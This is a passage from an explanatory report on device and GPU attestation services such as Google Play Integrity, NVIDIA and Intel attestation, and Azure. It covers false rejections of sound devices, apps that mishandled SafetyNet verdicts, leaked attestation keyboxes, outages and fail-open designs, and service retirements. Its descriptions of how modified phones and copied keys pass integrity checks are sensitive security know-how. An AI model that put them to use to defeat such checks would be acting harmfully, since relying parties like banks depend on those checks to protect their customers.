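Catching more of the unsound chips hardly changes these shares. With 100 unsound chips and the original 0.5% false rejection rate, a check that caught all of them would raise the share only from 16% to 17%. Cutting false rejections to a tenth would instead raise it to 66%. The last row also shows a problem for a successful agreement, since a failed check becomes weaker evidence that a chip is unsound as owners behave better.

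Checking each failing chip again works well if the errors are random, as with a dropped connection. If each sound chip has an independent 0.5% chance of failing each check, only two or three will fail twice, so nearly all the chips that do will be unsound. But a repaired Hopper GPU with an old driver fails every time, and so does a GrapheneOS phone that needs the device label. For these errors, the overseer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a repair record, newer reference values or an inspection.

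Systematic errors also occur in clusters. A wrong reference value affects every chip with the same repair or firmware, so the overseer might see no false rejections for months and then hundreds in a day, perhaps all from one data centre. An average false rejection rate of 0.5% would give little warning of such a cluster, which might look like coordinated cheating.

Google, Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA do not appear to have published a false rejection rate for any of these services. The closest figures are Google's estimates of how many responses its new definitions would change, which are not error rates. The count of 17,000 Pixel users comes from an unconfirmed support message and lacks the total needed to calculate a rate. To measure the false rejection rate, someone would have to decide what "sound" means to the relying party, then examine a sample of failing devices to establish which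 were sound. A vendor that sees only the attestation evidence can't do this alone.

### What users can do about a false rejection

The owner of a phone that fails integrity checks can see its certification status in the Play Store's settings, under "About". If something is wrong, a button there refreshes the status and brings up specific guidance. Developers can show similar dialogs inside their apps. These tools may help when the problem is temporary or the owner can correct it. On its Wallet support page, Google advises owners of phones with an alternative operating system to reinstall the original one. For an unmodified phone that used to work, Google suggests asking the manufacturer. Google is itself the manufacturer of the Pixel, and one Pixel owner shared what appeared to be an offer from Google of €95 off a new phone.

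Other users look for another provider. PrivSec.dev's *Maintained Compatibility List for International Banking Apps* collects users' reports of which apps work on GrapheneOS. Such a list can't keep up with every update. On 8 November the entry for ASN still didn't mention the Wero problem, because the last revision was made the day before the first report. For contactless payments, Keverenge lists alternatives to Google Wallet, including Curve Pay in Britain and the European Economic Area and CommBank in Australia. North America has about 35% of GrapheneOS's users but few such options. If a bank doesn't require its app for logging in, customers can also use its website, as the Rabobank customer did.

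Persuading the relying party has sometimes worked. Kia once told a customer that its app might identify GrapheneOS as a security risk. By June 2026, according to CyberInsider, GrapheneOS was saying that Kia and Hyundai had both officially added support months earlier, through an alternative verification method. In *myHyundai app has official GrapheneOS support*, a user quotes release notes that confirm this for Hyundai's app. Volkswagen's app does much the same job, so its requirement for Google's certification looks more like a choice than a technical necessity.

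GPU customers can email NVIDIA's attestation support or report a problem publicly on GitHub. They can upgrade a driver themselves, but if the reference values are wrong, only NVIDIA can issue new ones.

Formal complaints about banks have had less success, at least in two cases before Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services. In Kifid's *Uitspraak 2025 0292 Bindend* (2025), a customer objected that a bank's app no longer accepted Android 9, although other banks' apps and PayPal's still did. Kifid answered that each bank may weigh the risks itself and set stricter requirements for its own app. The case concerned an old operating system, but the reasoning would apply equally to an alternative one. Kifid (2024) rejected a complaint against ASN Bank for ending contactless payments through its own app. The customer did not consider Google Pay a good alternative, but Kifid held that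 this did not make the bank's decision unacceptable. Google's contactless payments would not have been an alternative at all for a GrapheneOS user.

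## Unsound devices that pass

Some unsound devices, such as the phone running four-year-old approved software, pass because the criterion is too lenient. Others pass even though the criterion would exclude them, either because the relying party mishandles a correct verdict or because someone gives the verifier false evidence about the device's condition.

### Apps that mishandled SafetyNet's verdicts

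Ibrahim and colleagues studied how apps handled verdicts in 2021, while SafetyNet was still in use. They searched the code of 163,773 popular Android apps for traces of the service. They ran the candidates on a Pixel 3a, using software to tap and swipe for about ten seconds, to see which ones requested a verdict. They found 62 and examined them by hand. None used SafetyNet fully correctly.

The most common mistake, made by 32 of the 62 apps, was to check the result on the phone. Someone who controls the phone can then change the app to ignore the result, which is the weakness SafetyNet was meant to remove. Ten restaurant apps had this flaw because they all used the same library. The library also tested only basicIntegrity, which could be true even for a phone with an unlocked bootloader.

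Rodriguez had warned developers about this mistake in 2017. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons it persisted. A library written by another company has no access to the developer's server, so it can only check the result on the phone. Google and others had also published sample apps that checked the result on the phone, and developers may have copied them.

PayPal's app, with more than 100 million downloads, and DigiLocker, an Indian app for official documents, left out the access key SafetyNet required, so every request returned an error instead of a verdict. The messaging app TextNow requested a verdict only when the user first opened it, so an owner could pass the check and then alter the phone.

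Ibrahim and colleagues then tried to defeat the checks. They succeeded in 16 of the 19 apps that react to tampering, or 84%. In a separate group of 14 apps that ran their own checks alongside SafetyNet, they defeated both kinds of check in five. The 19 comes from their results table. Their introduction also reports 84% but gives the total as 21 apps, which would make the rate 76%. The 21 may be the sum of the two successes, 16 and 5.

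*Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023), a systematic review, contrasts the 100% misuse rate with the "small set" of apps that had exploitable mistakes. The contrast is fair, since a missing check doesn't always give an attacker a way in. But that set was 21 of 62 apps, about a third, and an app can also count as unexploitable because it ignores the verdict, which leaves an attacker no check to defeat. Five of the 14 apps with their own checks turned out not to rely on SafetyNet's result.

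The 62 apps probably aren't typical of all apps that use SafetyNet either. The automated test couldn't log in, so it would have missed a banking app that requests a verdict only before a transfer. Only six of the 62 were for banking or finance.

### Which mistakes Play Integrity prevents

MacDonald and Herwig write that Google explicitly designed Play Integrity to eliminate this kind of misuse. It eliminates some of it:

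| Mistake with SafetyNet | Apps, out of 62 | With Play Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| App checks the result on the phone | 32 | Mostly prevented, because Google encrypts the result |
| App does not handle errors | 20 | Still possible |
| App checks only at its first launch | 14 | Still possible, though standard requests make frequent checks easier |
| Phone generates the nonce | 11 | Google limits replay of standard requests; still possible with classic ones |
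| Server verifies the result incorrectly | 11 | Google can verify the signature, but the server still has to compare the request details |
| App sends the server only part of the result | 4 | Mostly prevented by the encryption |
| App supplies a missing or wrong access key | 2 | Set-up mistakes can still cause errors |
| App relies on Google's test server | 1 | Prevented, since decryption on Google's servers is now the normal method |

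An app can make several mistakes, so the counts add up to 95.

Encryption makes the most difference because only Google's servers can decrypt the reply to a standard request, so an app that bypasses its developer's server can't read the verdict. A developer can still recreate the old problem by sending the decrypted verdict back to the phone and letting the app act on it. With classic requests, a developer who downloads the decryption keys could also put them in the app by mistake. Google tells developers to use those keys only on a secure server, but MacDonald and Herwig found private keys of some kind in the code of nine apps, so this mistake is plausible.

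Errors are harder to handle well. If an app treats an error as a pass, an attacker may be able to pass by causing one deliberately, but if it treats every error as tampering, it will reject honest customers with poor connections. Requiring another form of identification after repeated errors avoids both problems, though it slightly inconveniences the customer.

Most apps also still use classic requests, which leave more to the developer. MacDonald and Herwig found code that calls Play Integrity in 6,281 apps, and only 84 of them (1.3%) used standard requests alone. Many of the classic requests come from libraries, including Google's own login library. Those requests often protect the library provider's servers, so the app's developer has less opportunity to mishandle the verdict. But they don't protect a bank transfer unless the bank adds its own check. MacDonald and Herwig searched the apps'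 code, which can't show what each server does with its verdicts, so their results don't show how many of the old mistakes survive.

### Owners who want modified phones to pass

A perfectly written server can still receive a wrong verdict if the evidence behind it is false. Some people who supply false evidence are ordinary owners who have gained root access or installed an alternative operating system. Android Authority's *Google Play’s latest security change may break many Android apps* (2025) reports that they lose access to many banking, payment, medical, restaurant and gaming apps when their phones fail the integrity check. They mostly want those apps back. The article calls their number "minuscule" compared with the billions of other Android users.

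Some of these owners publish analyses of how the checks behave, some maintain tools, and others report what still passes. A person with little expertise can therefore use a discovery that took someone else months. Sharing also makes each discovery stop working sooner, because Google can read the same forums and see when many phones start to behave alike.

For years, Google has tightened its checks and phone owners have found ways around them. The early checks relied heavily on reports from the phone's software, which altered software could falsify. Google then began to use evidence signed by secure hardware but didn't require it everywhere, and owners found ways to make the service rely on the older software checks. In May 2025, Google closed that route on Android 13 and later by requiring hardware-backed evidence for all three device labels. Android Authority expected the easy workarounds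 to disappear, leaving owners to restore the original system or look for leaked attestation keys.

Google says the hardware requirement makes verdicts more resilient, which is reasonable because copying a key from secure hardware is much harder than changing what a program reports. But the requirement doesn't apply to Android 12 and earlier. Google can also issue temporary verdicts without hardware evidence, which would help an attacker who could make that evidence seem to be missing.

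Stricter checks mainly burden owners whose modified phones are secure. The verifier can't tell a careful owner's false evidence from a fraudster's, so a stricter check stops both. A careful owner who supplies false evidence gets the result the bank would want if it knew the phone was secure, but the bank has no way to know that.

### Copied keys

Hardware-backed evidence cannot be trusted if the key that signs it has leaked. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains how this has happened. A keybox is the package of attestation keys and certificates that a manufacturer loads onto a phone. Manufacturers should store it in a form that only that phone's secure hardware can open, so a copy is useless elsewhere. Some have instead shipped phones with keys in an unprotected form meant for testing.

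Google forbids this, but A-SIT Plus adds that automated certification tests can't practically detect every case, so Google relies partly on audits and manufacturers' assurances. A phone model can therefore pass hundreds of compatibility tests even though its most important secret is poorly protected.

Once someone has copied the key, a modified phone can sign a record that describes a locked bootloader and a certified system, and the record passes every cryptographic check. A fresh nonce doesn't prevent this, because whoever holds the key can sign a new record for each request.

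Google's remedy is to revoke the key. According to Google (2019), the reasons include accidental disclosure, mishandling and suspected extraction by an attacker. Google publishes a list of keys that verifiers should no longer trust. According to the Android Developers Blog, each entry is either "revoked", which is permanent, or "suspended", which is temporary, and gives a reason such as a compromised key or a software flaw. A bank that checks key attestation itself has to consult this list, or it will keep accepting evidence signed with revoked or suspended keys.

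### Why revocation also fails honest owners

Phones with factory-installed keys share each key across a large batch to protect privacy. If every phone signed with its own permanent key, any two apps could compare signatures and recognise the same phone. A signature from a shared key shows only that the phone belongs to the batch.

Sharing also means that Google can't revoke the copy without revoking the original. Suppose that 100,000 phones share a key and 200 modified phones use copies of it (both numbers are invented for illustration):

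| Google's choice | Modified phones that pass | Honest phones that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the key valid | 200 | 0 |
| Revoke the key | 0 | 100,000 |

After revocation, 100,200 phones fail because of that key, and only 200 of them (0.2%) are unsound. The honest owners can't replace the key themselves, but the owners of the 200 unsound phones can look for another leaked one. A revocation like this could be why Pixel 4 phones lost their certification in February 2026, though Google hasn't confirmed it.

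Google therefore has a reason to hesitate before revoking a widely shared key, and attackers benefit from any delay. A-SIT Plus says that Google monitors for compromised keys, considers how many devices a revocation would affect, and often acts quickly once people reuse a key on a large scale. A bank that uses Play Integrity may also be partly shielded from the effects of a revocation, because Google can fall back on other signals for unmodified phones. But Google must then distinguish these from modified phones using the weaker evidence that hardware attestation was meant to replace.

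Estimates differ on how long a leaked key remains useful. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that Google often revokes openly traded keys within days or a couple of weeks, and it regards many offers of long-lasting keys as scams. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) claims that leaked keys were still passing both Play Integrity and key attestation in August, and that the company spots maliciously used keys two months earlier on average. Licel sells that information, so it benefits if the gap looks large. Both accounts could be right, because a key that hundreds of hobbyists use attracts attention, while a fraudster who uses one sparingly may keep it for much longer.

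A-SIT Plus and Licel also disagree less than they seem to about who benefits from leaked keys. A-SIT Plus considers the keys a poor tool for spreading malware to thousands of victims, since the attacker would need a steady supply of valid keys and a way to make the victims' apps use them, and phishing is easier. Licel is concerned with fraud in remote identity checks, where the criminal can use their own phone, and A-SIT Plus agrees that leaked keys matter most when the attacker controls the device. A leaked key may make little difference to a bank whose main losses come from customers tricked by scammers, but it is much more serious for a relying party that needs to catch a dishonest owner.

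### Separate keys for each phone

Google's longer-term answer is to stop installing shared private keys in factories. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, gives two aims: to let phones recover after a compromise and to reduce the number of places where keys can leak. The replacement, Remote Key Provisioning, works like this:

1. Each phone generates its own permanent key pair. The private key never leaves the phone's secure environment, and the manufacturer sends only the public key to Google.
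2. When the owner connects the phone to the internet, the phone generates new attestation keys and asks Google to certify them. It signs the request with its permanent private key.
3. Google checks the request against the public key from the factory and returns certificates, which generally last for up to two months.
4. The phone gives each app a different attestation key, and requests more when the certificates expire or run out.

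A leaked key now affects far fewer people. If someone extracts one phone's attestation key, Google can revoke it without failing a batch of other people's phones. Even if Google doesn't notice, the certificate expires within about two months, whereas a leaked factory key can remain useful until Google revokes it. Google can also refuse new certificates to phones running software it knows is compromised. If the manufacturer fixes the software, the phones can get certificates again. Under the old system, a software fix could not restore a phone whose factory key had been revoked.

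Privacy no longer requires a shared key either, because apps see only temporary keys and each app sees a different one.

The change takes years to reach every phone. Android 12 introduced Remote Key Provisioning as an option. Bires expected Android 13 to make it mandatory, but according to A-SIT Plus, Android 15 is the version that requires it. Many older phones still depend on factory keys. A bank could reject all these phones, and A-SIT Plus considers that reasonable for services that need more assurance. But it also points out that many factory keys are well protected, so a blanket rule would reject many sound phones to exclude a few unsound ones.

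Remote provisioning requires phones to contact Google's servers regularly, so attestation can fail if that service goes down. Google also still relies on manufacturers to send it only public keys that come from genuine secure hardware.

Giving each device its own key does not protect that key from someone who can take the hardware apart. Research in 2025 showed that physical access can undermine attestation on servers too, which is a greater concern when the person with access is the one being checked.

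### Does Play Integrity cut abuse by 80%?

Google's main public evidence that its verdicts work is that apps with Play's integrity features have an 80% lower rate of unauthorised use than other apps. Elliott gave this figure in December 2024, a Google manager said "over 80%" in May 2025, and Elliott and Lynch gave 80% again that November. MacDonald and Herwig paraphrase it as an 80% reduction, which could suggest that Google measured the same apps before and after they adopted the service, but Google's wording describes a comparison between two groups of apps.

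Since developers chose which group to join, the gap could overstate or understate the real effect. Suppose that unauthorised use is 10% in apps without the service and 2% in apps with it, which is 80% less. The real effect depends on a number that nobody has observed, namely what the second group's rate would have been without the service:

| Rate the adopting apps would have had anyway | Rate with the service | Reduction due to the service |
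|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | None |
| 5% | 2% | 60% |
| 10% | 2% | 80% |
| 20% | 2% | 90% |

Google's figure is the true effect only in the third row. MacDonald and Herwig's data suggest that the groups do differ. They compared 321 banking apps that call Play Integrity with 12,526 that don't:

| Other protection | Apps that call Play Integrity | Apps that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the phone for signs of root access | 86.0% | 51.6% |
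| Checks for debugging tools and similar signs while running | 89.4% | 58.5% |
| Accepts only listed certificates for its connections | 10.3% | 2.9% |

Some of the 80% could therefore come from these other protections, or from developers who take more care. Play Integrity might instead prevent more than 80%, because apps with many downloads are more likely to use it and probably attract more abuse. An abuser turned away from one app may also move to another without the service, which widens the gap between the groups without reducing abuse overall.

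It is also unclear what Google counts as unauthorised. In a post on its security blog, Google describes the same 80% as lower usage "from unverified and untrusted sources". The post mentions both Play Integrity and a separate feature called automatic protection, which checks where the user got the app and can send them to Google Play. If the figure covers both features, part of the difference may come from blocking unofficial copies of apps rather than from checking the condition of the phone.

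The definition matters even more for false acceptances. If Google's own checks determine which sources are untrusted, a modified phone with a copied key counts as trusted. The figure would then stay the same or even improve if more devices deceived the checks.

A bank could run a better test on its own customers. Elliott and Lynch advise developers to introduce enforcement gradually, and the bank could choose at random which customers face it first. Comparing confirmed fraud between those customers and the rest, using customers' complaints and the bank's own investigations instead of Google's labels, would measure the effect of enforcement at that bank. To count false acceptances, the bank would also have to examine some of the phones that passed.

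## Outages, retirements and dependence on one verifier

Besides falsely rejecting or accepting a device, a verifier can fail to return any verdict because it is offline, has been retired, or does not serve the customer making the request. The relying party then learns nothing about the device but still has to decide whether to let it proceed.

Composite attestation is especially vulnerable to outages because Intel issues no token for a processor and its GPUs when NVIDIA's service is down. Intel warns that a slow response from NVIDIA can also prevent a token from being issued, because the nonce may expire first, and recommends that customers' software retry automatically.

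### How downtime adds up

Suppose that a company's encrypted model can start only when three services work: Intel Trust Authority, NVIDIA's attestation service and the company's key store. If they are available for fractions a₁, a₂ and a₃ of the year, and their failures are independent, then

hours without a key each year = 8,760 × (1 − a₁ × a₂ × a₃)

| Services the model needs | Expected downtime a year |
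|---|---|
| One service at 99.9% | 9 hours |
| Three services at 99.9% | 26 hours |
| Two services at 99.9% and one at 99% | 105 hours |

If the three failures always coincided, the second row would fall to 9 hours. If they never overlapped, it would stay at about 26.

The 99.9% figures are assumptions, but 99% is NVIDIA's own target. NVIDIA (2025) applies it to each calendar month, which permits about seven hours of downtime. The service may do much better, since the target only determines when customers can claim a credit. Customers could also experience more downtime than this without NVIDIA missing the target, because it does not count gaps shorter than 15 minutes, maintenance (planned or unplanned) or the effects of cyberattacks. NVIDIA measures availability by whether a health-check address returns something other than a server error, so the service could turn away many requests and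 still count as available. NVIDIA compensates customers only with extra subscription time matching the interruption.

### What has failed so far

Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Phala (a company that runs confidential VMs for customers) publish incident records, but these are often too brief to show whether attestation itself failed.

| Start | Service | What failed | Duration | Did attestation fail? |
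|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2023 | Play Integrity | Google gave no cause | 32 hours | Probably, for "a significant subset of users" |
| 24 May 2024 | Play Integrity | Some requests from developers' servers | 52 hours | Intermittently |
| 10 June 2025 | NVIDIA's cloud services | NVIDIA gave no details | 2 hours 40 minutes | Unknown |
| 29 August 2025 | One of Phala's servers | Intel software that produces quotes | 3 hours 21 minutes | Yes, for every VM on the server |
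| 7 February 2026 | Azure in the West US region | Power to a data centre | 20 hours 26 minutes | Unclear |

The Phala case is the best documented. According to Phala's *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025), each server needs its own copy of an Intel program that signs attestation quotes. On one server, this program sent malformed requests for the processor's certificate data, received an error and stopped working. Phala had no alarm for this and learned of the failure from a customer 71 minutes later. Until a restart fixed the program, no VM on the server could get attestation and no new VMs could start. A second verifier would not have helped, because the server had no evidence to send.

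NVIDIA's incident is much harder to interpret. NVIDIA reported only that "NGC services" (NVIDIA GPU Cloud) had problems from 08:40 to 11:20 Pacific time. Its status page lists the attestation, manifest and certificate-status services as separate components, but the incident notice doesn't name any of them.

In the Azure incident, a transformer failed and the generators started, but a control system fault kept the data centre from switching to them before its batteries ran out. Microsoft's *Mitigated* (2026), an alert from that day, lists Azure Attestation along with more than 100 other services in the region. Microsoft's later review, in *Azure status history* (2026), doesn't mention Azure Attestation, but it reports that Key Vault failed intermittently and that some confidential VMs could not start. A customer could therefore have been unable to unlock a model even if Azure Attestation worked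 throughout.

This incident also shows why it is risky to assume that failures are independent. If a customer keeps the VM, the key store and the verifier in one region, a single transformer fault can affect all three. The key-release policy described earlier accepts tokens only from the shared attestation service for West Europe. Its "anyOf" line allows alternatives, so the company could add a second rule naming the service in another region. The company would also need a copy of the key and a machine outside the affected region.

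Four days earlier, automatic retries had made another Azure outage worse. Microsoft had mistakenly blocked access to files that new VMs need. When it restored access, the backlog of requests overwhelmed the service behind managed identities, which Azure VMs use to prove their identity to other services. Retries added to the load, and Azure redirected some of them from East US to West US, where they overloaded the service as well. For about six hours, requests for identity tokens could fail in both regions. A VM that needed a token for Key Vault could have passed attestation and still not received its key. Intel's advice to retry is sound, but the software should wait longer after each failure.

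### Google's record on Play Integrity

Google's *All incidents reported for Play Integrity API* lists 16 incidents between August 2023 and September 2026. Eight lasted less than five hours and six lasted more than a day. The most recent, on 1 September 2026, lasted 4 hours 22 minutes, and Google gave no cause in the list.

The durations add up to about 51 days, but Play Integrity was not down for all that time. The longest incident, which lasted 20 days in October and November 2024, was not an outage. Google's *Incident affecting Play Integrity API* (2024) attributed the failing phones to an Android security incident that Google was working to fix with a device partner. On 1 November, more phones stopped receiving the strong label, which Google described as "working as intended". This might look like an outage to a bank, since labels suddenly disappear in both cases, but here retrying would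 not bring them back.

The second-longest incident began on 23 June 2026 and lasted 15 days. In its notice, Google identified the problem as a delay for apps enabling Play Integrity for the first time, so an established banking app may not have been affected.

In May 2024, some requests from developers' servers to Google failed, according to Google's notice for 24 May 2024 and its incident list. These included requests to decrypt verdicts, the last step of the check, so a phone could pass while a bank's server was unable to read the result. A bank that had downloaded the decryption keys for classic requests would not have needed Google's server for that step.

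Google's announcements are often too late to guide a bank's response. On 18 August 2025, Google posted *Incident affecting Play Integrity API* (2025) when a 100-minute incident had already lasted 75 minutes. It took nine days to announce an incident in June 2026. An incident can also continue after Google stops posting updates. *Incident affecting Play Integrity API* (2023) ends by reporting that the problem was resolved for the "vast majority" of affected users and that there would be no more updates for the rest. A bank that wants to recognise an outage quickly has to watch its own traffic. If 3% of its customers normally return no verdict and the share jumps to 60%, the cause is probably an outage rather than a sudden wave of fraud.

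### Fail-open and fail-closed

A relying party fails closed if it refuses an action when no verdict arrives, and fails open if it allows the action. During the October 2023 outage, a bank that failed closed would have turned away honest customers for more than a day, while one that failed open would have let them pay but also accepted phones it would normally have refused.

Failing open, which means accepting a device when the verifier can't be reached, is risky because an attacker can create an outage. An attacker who owns the phone or server often controls its network connection, and can bypass the check by blocking the route to the verifier, without a leaked key or an altered app. Failing open makes sense only where a missed check would do little harm, or where the relying party can tell a general outage from one device that has stopped responding.

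When a product fails closed, meaning it won't run without a passing verdict, a verifier outage can take the product down too. Azure confidential VMs do not start if they fail attestation, which protects the data on their disks but can also keep a hospital's or bank's system offline. That downtime can do more harm than the check was meant to prevent, especially if most machines are sound.

Reusing a recent verdict is a compromise. Suppose that a company accepts verdicts for eight hours and renews them every hour. When an outage begins, the oldest verdict in use is one hour old, so every machine can continue for at least seven more hours. In general,

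longest outage that every machine survives = lifetime of a verdict − time between checks

Reusing an earlier verdict for seven hours would cover outages as long as NVIDIA's and Phala's, but not one of 20 hours. An attacker who breaks into a machine just after a check would have up to eight hours before the verdict expires. This is still much safer than failing open, which sets no limit. Reuse doesn't help a new machine, which has no earlier verdict.

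A bank can also vary its response with the value of the action. During an outage, it might let customers see their balances and make small payments to people they have paid before, but require another form of identification for larger payments.

### Services that closed for good

A relying party can wait for an outage to end, but it has to change its software when a service closes. Intel closed its oldest attestation service for SGX enclaves on 2 April 2025. The service used Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a signature method that lets a processor prove it is genuine without revealing which processor it is. Intel says that many products that used the service were past the end of their servicing lifetimes, and that it decided to concentrate on newer products, which support only a different method.

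Intel offered two replacements. Customers could move to Intel Trust Authority, which keeps Intel as the verifier, or run their own verifier with a set of tools called Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). Neither would help the owner of a processor that worked only with EPID, because nobody would be left to produce a verdict on it, even if the hardware was in perfect condition.

A customer that runs a verifier is still exposed to retirements, because the verifier needs Intel's certificates and reference data. According to Scott_R_Intel's *End of Life Reminder (Oct 31, 2025)*, Intel planned to close two old versions of the interface for this data by the end of October 2025. Intel first announced the change in late 2022. From then on, the old versions included a warning with every response, but only in a header that software receives and people rarely read.

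Google also gave developers about two and a half years to replace SafetyNet, but many didn't do so in time. It declared SafetyNet obsolete in June 2022, four months after introducing Play Integrity. It moved the closing date from June 2024 to January 2025 (Google, 2024).

### How apps responded to SafetyNet's end

For their AttestLens study, MacDonald and Herwig downloaded 125,421 Android apps in April 2025, three months after the closure, from AndroZoo, an archive maintained by the University of Luxembourg. To learn what to look for, they built small apps that used each Google service and compiled them with and without obfuscation, which scrambles the names in an app's code. They then searched the downloaded apps for pieces of text that had survived obfuscation.

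MacDonald and Herwig found neither service in roughly 90% of apps, with some variation between categories:

| Category | Apps | Neither service | SafetyNet only, as a share of apps with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular (at least a million downloads) | 69,312 | 86.7% | 30.3% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 89.7% | 75.8% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,371 | 90.5% | 77.3% |
| Government | 814 | 87.2% | 84.6% |
| Games | 20,000 | 95.0% | 75.0% |
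| Random sample | 20,000 | 90.9% | 78.3% |

Some apps belong to more than one category. Popular apps were much more likely to have moved to Play Integrity, so the share of people who use an app with it is probably much higher than the share of apps that contain it.

Of the 12,847 banking apps, 1,005 referred only to SafetyNet, which no longer existed, and just 321 contained Play Integrity. If those 1,005 apps had stopped working without a SafetyNet verdict, their customers would have been locked out since January. MacDonald and Herwig infer that the apps either did not use SafetyNet to protect their main functions or failed open (kept working without a verdict). A bank whose app failed open may still believe that it is checking customers' phones.

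Two explanations are less worrying. Some apps may contain SafetyNet code that they never run, perhaps because a developer disabled the check but left the code in place. Others may have stopped working unnoticed, since the archive includes apps that nobody maintains. The study can't show how many apps fall into each group.

MacDonald and Herwig also examined earlier versions of the government apps, 4,271 files in all. Only nine apps moved from SafetyNet to Play Integrity. Seven removed SafetyNet without replacing it, and 90 kept it without adding Play Integrity. (Their table of categories gives 88 such apps, without explaining the difference.) More than half of the government apps had gone over two and a half years without an update, so for many of them SafetyNet's closing date made no difference. MacDonald and Herwig reported various problems to the developers of more than 110 apps, mostly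 government ones, and fewer than 5% replied.

### Apps that depend on Play Integrity without choosing it

Many developers may not know that their apps use Play Integrity. MacDonald and Herwig found its code in 7,323 apps. In 2,393 of them (33%), the code appeared only in third-party packages. They say in their introduction that most references are only in such packages, but their counts by app don't support this. Of the 7,323 apps, 1,042 contained the Play Integrity library but no code that called it.

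Among the 6,281 apps that did call it, the calls came from these places:

| Source of the calls | Apps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own code only | 142 | 2% |
| Other suppliers' code only | 1,721 | 27% |
| Both | 4,418 | 70% |

Google itself was the largest of these suppliers. The login package from Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers, appeared in 3,880 apps. Advertising and analytics companies came next, and Visa's code appeared in 14 apps.

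If an app's login package relies on Play Integrity, an outage can stop customers from logging in even though the app's developer never decided to use the service. The developer also can't choose whether the package lets customers in or blocks them when the check is unavailable. But the package's supplier can replace an old attestation service for thousands of apps with one update, provided that their developers install it.

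The study's method limits what we can conclude from these numbers. Finding text in an app's code doesn't establish that the app ever runs that code, and the search might miss code that a developer has disguised more thoroughly than the code in MacDonald and Herwig's test apps. They classified an app as a banking app if its package name contained "bank". A check of 59 such apps found only two that didn't belong, but it couldn't measure how many banking apps the rule missed. An app with neither Google service may still use attestation, because a bank can check key attestation itself or use a phone maker's scheme.

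### NVIDIA's API keys and licence

A vendor can change a service's terms without closing it. In 2025, NVIDIA announced that from 15 August its three attestation services would require API keys, which identify the customer making a request. It would limit the rate of requests without a key.

The deadline seems to have been less strict than the announcement suggested, and requests without a key apparently still worked, though less reliably. Since January 2025, NVIDIA's service had checked customers' authorisation but processed their requests whatever the result, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*. In March 2026, NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* still described keys as an optional step that would become mandatory for production use. Intel warned in June 2026 that NVIDIA did not guarantee availability to customers without a key and might throttle their requests.

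The preparations also caused some disruption. On 5 August 2025, ten days before the deadline, NVIDIA changed how software had to present the key. The change was incompatible with older software versions, so customers who had adopted keys early had to upgrade.

Until December 2024, a GPU with a pre-release driver could pass even though NVIDIA had put the certificate for that driver's reference values on hold. NVIDIA then made such GPUs fail unless the customer's request included a special setting. The change was sensible, since few customers would want to trust unfinished software by default, but it could have made a working test machine start to fail without any change to its hardware or software.

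By September 2026, NVIDIA required a paid licence for commercial use of its confidential computing software and services, and its availability target applied only to customers with that licence (NVIDIA, 2026). Development remained free. NVIDIA's January 2025 terms for research users offered the free services "as is", with no availability target and no permission for production use.

The 2026 terms give end users some protection. A cloud company that stores copies of NVIDIA's results must pass them on accurately, publish how often it refreshes them, and promptly tell its customers when NVIDIA revokes something. It must not stop those customers from going to NVIDIA directly. A relying party can therefore check whether the cloud company's copy is out of date, but the check itself depends on NVIDIA.

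### Quotas and excluded customers

Google's default limit for Play Integrity is 10,000 requests a day. MacDonald and Herwig note that a developer can ask for a higher limit, but only if the app is available on Google Play. A bank with 200,000 customers who each open its app once a day would need 20 times the default. If the bank distributed its app only through its own website, it could call Play Integrity but could not ask for a higher limit.

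Intel Trust Authority slows requests beyond 1,000 per five minutes. This limit is ample for routine checks but could delay recovery from a power cut. A data centre attesting 100,000 GPUs, with eight in each composite request, would need 12,500 requests, which would take about an hour if the limit applied to the whole site.

Intel does not offer Trust Authority to customers living in China, and doesn't explain why in its introduction to the service. A relying party that accepted only Trust Authority tokens would therefore exclude these customers, however well they maintained their machines. This kind of restriction matters for any agreement between countries, since a verifier that one party cannot use is a poor choice for judging that party's compliance.

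### Ways to rely less on one verifier

A relying party can take over some of the verifier's work, but it usually still needs something from the vendor:

| Alternative | What each check no longer needs | What the vendor still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| A bank checks Android key attestation itself | Google's verdict | Root certificate, revocation list and, for newer phones, attestation keys |
| A customer runs a verifier for Intel processors | Intel Trust Authority | Certificates and reference data |
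| A customer runs NVIDIA's local verifier | NVIDIA's attestation service | Manifests and certificate statuses |
| A customer also keeps copies of NVIDIA's data | A live connection to NVIDIA | Updates to those copies |

A bank is most independent of Google during a short outage if it uses key attestation directly. Its server can store Google's root certificate and revocation list, so it doesn't have to contact Google for every payment and has no daily quota. Certificates on phones with remote provisioning generally last up to two months, so most of these phones could continue through an outage of a few hours. The bank would still have to follow changes to Google's root, and write and maintain the rules that Google now supplies. It would also lose Play Integrity's information about the app and the account.

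Customers who run a GPU verifier locally can still depend on NVIDIA. NVIDIA's local verifier doesn't work on an isolated network unless the customer provides copies of the manifests and certificate statuses. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product called Trust Outpost that stores this data on the customer's premises, but customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. Trustee, a verifier that customers can run themselves, may not remove the dependence either, because in NVIDIA's instructions for using it with GPUs, it sends the evidence to NVIDIA's remote service.

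Stored copies also delay the effect of a revocation. If a company refreshes its copies once a week, a GPU whose key NVIDIA revoked on Monday could keep passing checks until the following Monday. Refreshing every hour removes most of that delay, but a much shorter outage at NVIDIA will then disrupt the company's checks. Choosing the lifetime of a verdict involves the same tradeoff.

A second verifier helps only to the extent that the two fail at different times. Two independent verifiers, each available 99% of the time, would both be down for about 53 minutes a year (8,760 × 0.01 × 0.01 hours). If both had to fetch manifests from one NVIDIA server with the same availability, both would be down for at least 88 hours a year.

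MacDonald and Herwig list three alternatives to Google's service that phone makers offer. Huawei's Safety Detect checks whether a phone is rooted, unlocked or vulnerable, and it works on both Android and Huawei's HarmonyOS. Samsung's Knox attestation uses the phone's hardware to verify the phone's condition, and Xiaomi installs a certificate on its phones to support attestation. A bank that wanted to replace Google entirely would need to support several of these schemes and compare their different criteria. It would also be trusting each manufacturer to judge its own phones, as NVIDIA judges its own GPUs.

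### The competition objection

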